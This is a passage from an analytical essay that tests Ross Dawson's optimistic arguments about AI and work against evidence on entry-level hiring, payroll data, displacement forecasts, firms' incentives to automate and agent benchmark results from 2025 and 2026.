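History supports Dawson on the quantity of new work. About 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, according to research by David Autor and colleagues reviewed in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). The evidence that faster change creates more new work is weaker. By Autor's measure, the share of work in job titles added in the previous decade rose from 3.8 per cent in 1990 to 11.4 per cent in 2000. A different count, by Jeffrey Lin, fell from 8.2 to 4.4 per cent over the same period.

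New jobs also tend to appear with other employers. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, newly founded American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million. In a model of AI's effects, Esposito and Zhang found that fast change, which Dawson welcomes, cut paid hours more than slow change did. A sudden gain in efficiency cut hours by 4.6 per cent at once, because new and growing businesses took time to hire. The same gain spread over seven years cut them by only about a quarter of one per cent, and hours recovered after about seven years.

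Dawson's sixth reason is that AI will teach workers the new jobs, including people who have no access to good education. The studies that Aouad and colleagues review partly support him. AI tutoring may help a great deal where teachers are scarce, but it has held students back in some other settings. In one randomized trial, software developers learned a new set of programming tools with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17 per cent lower on a later test on the tools. Developers kept learning if they asked the AI about concepts or adapted its suggestions, but not if they simply handed it the work.

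For the tenth reason, Dawson cites humanity's record of adapting, from the Ice Age to remote work during Covid, and calls human adaptability "unlimited". But humans had many generations to adapt to the Ice Age, and most people who worked from home during the pandemic kept the same occupation, so neither example is much like a middle-aged worker learning a new trade. Smith, who shares Dawson's optimism about comparative advantage, says in Noahpinion that people have always had trouble retraining, and cites American industrial regions that never adjusted smoothly to losing factory jobs. Dawson does say on his web page that "all or most" people will need support to change jobs.

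### Choices by employers and society

Dawson's remaining reasons depend on what employers and governments choose to do. Reason eight repeats his argument to Choudary about attracting talent, and reason nine is that companies that redesign work early will gain a large advantage. Dawson adds that companies will need top talent "not least to implement the best AI systems", so some of the people they compete for may build systems that replace other workers.

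The thirteenth reason, shared prosperity, addresses a worry Dawson had held for years. In the post *Earning a living*, Dawson (2020) wrote that real pay in the United States had risen by 9 per cent over four decades while productivity rose by 72 per cent. He blamed automation for part of the growing gap between high and low earners, and warned that such trends would "tear society apart" if they continued indefinitely. In the 2024 report he argues that businesses need prosperous customers, so "everyone will be aligned" in spreading prosperity, though he admits that the pathways "are not clearly defined". Businesses also needed prosperous customers throughout the four decades he described in 2020, yet pay lagged behind productivity.

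*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, uses a model to show how that can happen even when every company sees the danger. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but shares with its competitors the sales lost when that worker spends less. In the paper's illustrative figures, a worker costs $100 and AI does the same work for $30, so the firm saves $70. If the displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest in that industry, the industry loses $35 in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that made the cut bears only $3.50 of that.

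Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for the firms as a group, up to about twice as much when there are many competitors. A promise to hold back would not last, because any firm gains by breaking it. Dawson is right that companies share an interest in prosperous customers, but in this model that interest does not change what any one of them does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that retraining reduces this excess automation, and that a universal basic income helps people without changing firms' incentives. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the lost sales that the firm ignores, removes the excess completely. The argument depends on displaced workers losing income. If they soon found other work at the same pay, sales would not fall and there would be no excess.

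## Entry-level jobs, forecasts of mass displacement and the evidence, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Ross Dawson called the disappearance of entry-level jobs a trillion-dollar challenge. In November he wrote that the deeper fallacy was assuming that demand for human labour is fixed. He worried about how people start their careers but still expected there to be enough work overall. Both views can be right if companies keep hiring experienced people while beginners struggle to find a first job. American payroll records from 2022 to 2026 broadly fit this pattern.

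### How beginners learn

Matt Beane had used the trillion-dollar figure a few weeks earlier, when Dawson interviewed him for *Matt Beane on the 3 Cs of skill development, AI augmentation design* (Dawson, 2025). Beane, who teaches at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studies how people learn to work with intelligent machines. He said he had done "some arithmetic" and that it was "all estimation", so the figure indicates little more than that the problem is very large.

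Beane's argument is mainly about skill. People become skilled, he said, by "attempting to solve complicated problems with an expert nearby", and training courses help much less than companies assume. According to UC Santa Barbara, he spent hundreds of hours watching operations and interviewing people in hospitals. In traditional surgery, a trainee and a surgeon both have their hands inside the patient. A surgical robot lets one person do the whole operation from a console. The surgeon can still hand over the controls, but the trainee will be slower and make more mistakes, so there is never a good time to do it. Beane expects the same in law, finance and software, where even juniors who get a job may learn little from it.

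This weakens one of the reasons for optimism Dawson gave in 2024, that AI would teach people the new jobs, because if Beane is right, good lessons can't replace taking part in the work.

Beane described two remedies. In an inverted apprenticeship, a junior shows a senior colleague how to use AI and gets access to harder problems in return. This can go well but often doesn't, and some versions exploit the junior. The second remedy came from interviews about generative AI with more than 80 organizations that develop software. Some senior engineers give four or five juniors an impossible assignment, such as three weeks of work in a few hours, that they can attempt only by using AI heavily. The senior engineer then shows the juniors roughly where the faults are and leaves them to work out what is wrong.

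Beane said such groups produce about ten times as much as before. Several organizations seem to have invented the method independently, which suggests that it meets a need. But interviews can't establish how much the juniors learned, and the method doesn't determine how many of them a company will hire.

Dawson replied that the problem was "not destiny" and made more general proposals of his own. He wanted to change senior staff's attitudes and the way organizations allocate work, and suggested that AI could prompt people to talk to a particular colleague at the right moment. He also returned to his idea of fluid talent, which he saw partly as a way for people to learn. Writing in *Strategy, AI & Human Judgement* in September, Claire (2025) introduced a podcast in which Dawson discussed how companies could "completely" reimagine threatened entry-level jobs to benefit both the worker and the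 business.

One option is to make juniors supervisors of AI. In November, Dawson's newsletter mentioned a discussion in his online community about the consulting firm KPMG, which was training junior consultants to lead teams of AI agents. Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic (2025), in *The Perils of Using AI to Replace Entry-Level Jobs*, similarly want AI to do routine tasks while people concentrate on judgement, creativity and collaboration. But juniors have often acquired their judgement by doing routine tasks. A new consultant who has never built a financial model may not notice when an agent builds a bad one. Juniors in these roles would therefore still need Beane's nearby expert, whose time is expensive.

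An employer also has a reason to let somebody else pay for that time, because a company that trains a beginner for three years may lose her to a competitor that trained nobody. Beane answered that ambitious people will leave employers whose work doesn't build their skills, much as Dawson argues that companies that complement their staff will attract talent. But Beane also accepted that many companies would be right to hire fewer juniors. Each could save money while the economy ran short of experienced workers.

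### Growing demand and shrinking employment

Economists use the term "lump of labour fallacy" for the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. Dawson is right to reject it, because when products get cheaper, people buy more of them or spend the savings on something else. But demand for labour can fall as well as rise.

Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units, or ten each, and AI doubles each worker's output to 20. The company then needs 75 workers if sales rise to 1,500 units and 125 if they rise to 2,500. Demand grew in both cases, but employment grew only in the second, because sales have to more than double for the company to need extra workers.

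The outcome depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Imas points out that a sector will need fewer workers if price cuts don't increase demand for what it makes. Companies might want many times more software if it were cheap, but cheaper tax preparation would lead few people to file more returns. Customers who save money on their tax returns can spend it elsewhere, which may create jobs in other industries. The example also assumes that every extra unit needs some human work. If AI can make the extra units alone, sales can rise without any hiring.

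Total employment can also rise while entry-level jobs fall. Suppose the 100 workers were 40 experienced people and 60 beginners, and the company grew to 125 workers, with 95 experienced people and 30 beginners. Employment would have risen by a quarter while entry-level jobs halved. In *The most reassuring argument about AI and jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) argues that the best explanation for why AI won't destroy jobs across the economy also explains why beginners are struggling to get hired.

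### The newsletters and their incentives

Dawson's newsletter has continued to make the optimistic case, mostly by summarizing other people's work. The November 2025 issue reported research on human-intensive tasks, which depend on empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. Tasks that entered American occupations between 2016 and 2024 scored 0.256 standard deviations higher on these qualities than existing tasks. The newsletter called this "a clear directional shift" towards human-intensive work. However, most of those years came before generative AI was in wide use, and a list of new tasks doesn't show how many people do them.

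In a May 2026 newsletter, Dawson and his team summarized the views of Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has founded several AI companies. Ng rejected predictions of mass unemployment, citing strong hiring of software engineers and an American unemployment rate of 4.3 per cent. He expected an "AI jobapalooza", with many new engineering roles outside the technology industry. He also argued that AI companies gain from frightening people about jobs, because they can charge closer to a salary for a product that seems to replace an employee. Dawson and his team added that "following the incentives is as important as following the data".

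A low overall unemployment rate is weak evidence about beginners, who are a small part of the workforce. The headlines of Dawson's summer issues have a similar limitation. They included "increased grad hiring" on 14 June, "no job apocalypse" on 28 June and "AI-exposed jobs increase" on 12 July, though the 16 August issue listed "deskilling" beside the latest employment news. The July headline is accurate but incomplete. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI was 0.1 per cent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier. It was 1.1 per cent higher in the least exposed occupations and 1.3 per cent lower among workers aged 22 to 25.

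The newsletter's advice about incentives applies to optimists too. Ng's businesses include online AI courses, which sell better if people expect them to lead to new jobs. Dawson sells talks, advice and software. He advertises his keynotes and strategy sessions in *AI for better understanding, building a Humans + AI brain*. The May issue that carried Ng's argument also included an invitation for organizations to test Dawson's strategy platform, Fraxios. In *The Skill Code for entry level jobs, economics of superintelligence, future visions*, Dawson followed his recommendation of the Beane interview with an offer to visit companies while he was in the Middle East.

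Dawson's business benefits if boards and executives believe that AI's effects depend on their choices and that they need help choosing. That incentive doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to check his claims against evidence from people who don't share it. He was making similar arguments in 2014, long before he had AI strategy software to sell. The pessimists aren't all selling AI either. Fortune (2026) reported in July that almost 200 economists had warned of displacement caused by AI.

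### Two forecasts of mass displacement

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent. He expected companies to use AI at first to help their staff, and then increasingly to do the work itself. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that earlier technologies were a poor guide because AI is improving faster than people can retrain, and it covers so many mental abilities that displaced workers can't easily move to similar jobs that haven't been automated.

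That second point is a serious objection to Dawson's use of history. A farm worker displaced by a tractor could take a factory job because tractors couldn't do factory work, but an office worker who retrains may find that AI can do the new job too. However, this argument is about what AI could do, and for the forecast to come true within five years, companies would also have to reorganize quickly enough to use it. Lichtenberg reported in June 2026 that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had "walked back their predictions". The original period runs until May 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

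Adam Dorr, research director of the think tank RethinkX, told the *Guardian* in July 2025 that by 2045 machines would be able to do almost all human work better and more cheaply. He bases this on the history of products such as cars and digital cameras, which usually took most of their market within 15 to 20 years of winning the first few per cent. He expects machines to replace human labour as cars replaced horses and digital cameras replaced film. He allows for a few exceptions, such as politicians and sports coaches, but says there are far too few of these jobs to employ everyone.

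Dorr's last point is a good reply to Dawson's claim that people will pay for human service. Dorr's analogy with cameras is weaker, because a digital camera replaced a film camera by doing the same thing, whereas workers do thousands of different things and can change what they do. His date of 2045 depends on AI and robots doing nearly all of those things well and cheaply, including physical work, and adoption curves for cameras can't establish that. Martin Ford, who has long warned about automation, makes a similarly broad case in *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs* (In These Times, August 2026), where he expects AI to disrupt "virtually every industry".

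### What payroll records show

The most detailed evidence on beginners comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up, and compared employment in these groups for workers of different ages.

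Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110, taking November 2022 as 100). This gap is the study's main figure.

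Most of the 19 per cent gap for young workers came from firms hiring fewer of them, so it does not mean that 19 per cent lost their jobs. Some of those not hired may have found work in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6 per cent across the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

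Earlier versions of the study gave shortfalls of 13 and then 16 per cent, but they used a different method that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Under the new method, the shortfall widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.

The study also found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where they mostly used it to complement their own work. This fits Dawson's distinction between automation and augmentation. It doesn't prove his advice to employers, though, because the classification comes from records of how people used Claude for different tasks, not from what each employer decided to do. Some work may be easier to automate. The study also found that firms were adjusting the number of people they employed, not their base pay. So far, that is evidence against Choudary's main warning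 that AI will reduce salaries before it reduces jobs.

Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the differences between more and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Using a fixed group of firms also leaves out new ones, where new kinds of work often start, but the result held when the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample.

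There are still good reasons to suspect AI. Higher interest rates can't easily explain a gap that kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap isn't confined to technology either, since it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, exposed occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later decline was more than a correction of a hiring boom.

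Comparisons between firms give conflicting answers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reviews work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. Adopters also removed tasks that AI could do from their advertisements for junior jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI caused the decline, one would expect a larger effect at firms that encouraged its use. But encouragement is a rough measure, because a firm can urge its staff to use a chatbot without reorganizing anything, and another can stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work later.

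Broader surveys found smaller effects. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a study by Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, which found that recent graduates were having slightly more trouble finding work than more experienced ones, but that the gap was too small to suggest technology was the main cause. Recent graduates' mix of jobs had also moved a little further from that of older graduates. This result conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to, because a survey of all graduates includes many in occupations that AI barely affects. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

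### Employers' plans and layoffs

The best-known optimistic forecast is in the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which surveyed more than 1,000 large employers. It projects 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost ones between 2025 and 2030, a net gain of 78 million. But most of these changes come from causes other than AI, such as ageing populations and the move to cleaner energy. The report attributes 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the lost ones to AI and information processing, a net gain of 2 million.

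Employers' plans are less reassuring. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that 40 per cent of employers expect to reduce their workforce where AI can automate tasks. It also cites Bloomberg estimates that AI could replace 53 per cent of a market research analyst's tasks but only 9 per cent of the manager's. That difference would lead firms to cut junior jobs first. Still, these are plans and estimates, and the employers answered in 2024, when AI agents could do much less.

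Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off more than 1.5 million people a month for all reasons. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may not mention AI's role in theirs. More importantly, a count of layoffs excludes people who were never hired, and the payroll study found most of the effect in reduced hiring. Goldman also estimates that data-centre-related construction employs 319,000 more people than expected from the earlier trend. However, those jobs are of little use to a graduate who wanted to be a market analyst, and many will end when the buildings are finished.

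### Whole projects

All this evidence comes from a period when AI was improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, against about 21 per cent for two other leading models.

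This is a harder test for Dawson's position than most benchmarks, because it measures finished projects rather than separate tasks. His May 2026 newsletter summarized an argument by Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, that AI does about the first 80 per cent of most tasks and leaves the most valuable part to experts. The newsletter commented that this last part "remains stubbornly human". The best agent now also does that part on four in ten of the benchmark's projects.

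Someone still has to work out which four of the ten projects are good enough and repair the other six. This is the kind of skilled work that Dawson expects people to keep, and it requires experience. If the success rate keeps rising, there will be less of it, and a freelancer who makes a living selling complete projects has no other part of the job to fall back on.

The index doesn't measure employment, and companies usually take years to reorganize around a new technology. But the payroll records end in June 2026, five months before Anthropic published Fable 5.2's score. The records show that AI had not caused widespread job losses by that June. They are weaker evidence of what companies will do with systems that can complete far more of the work.
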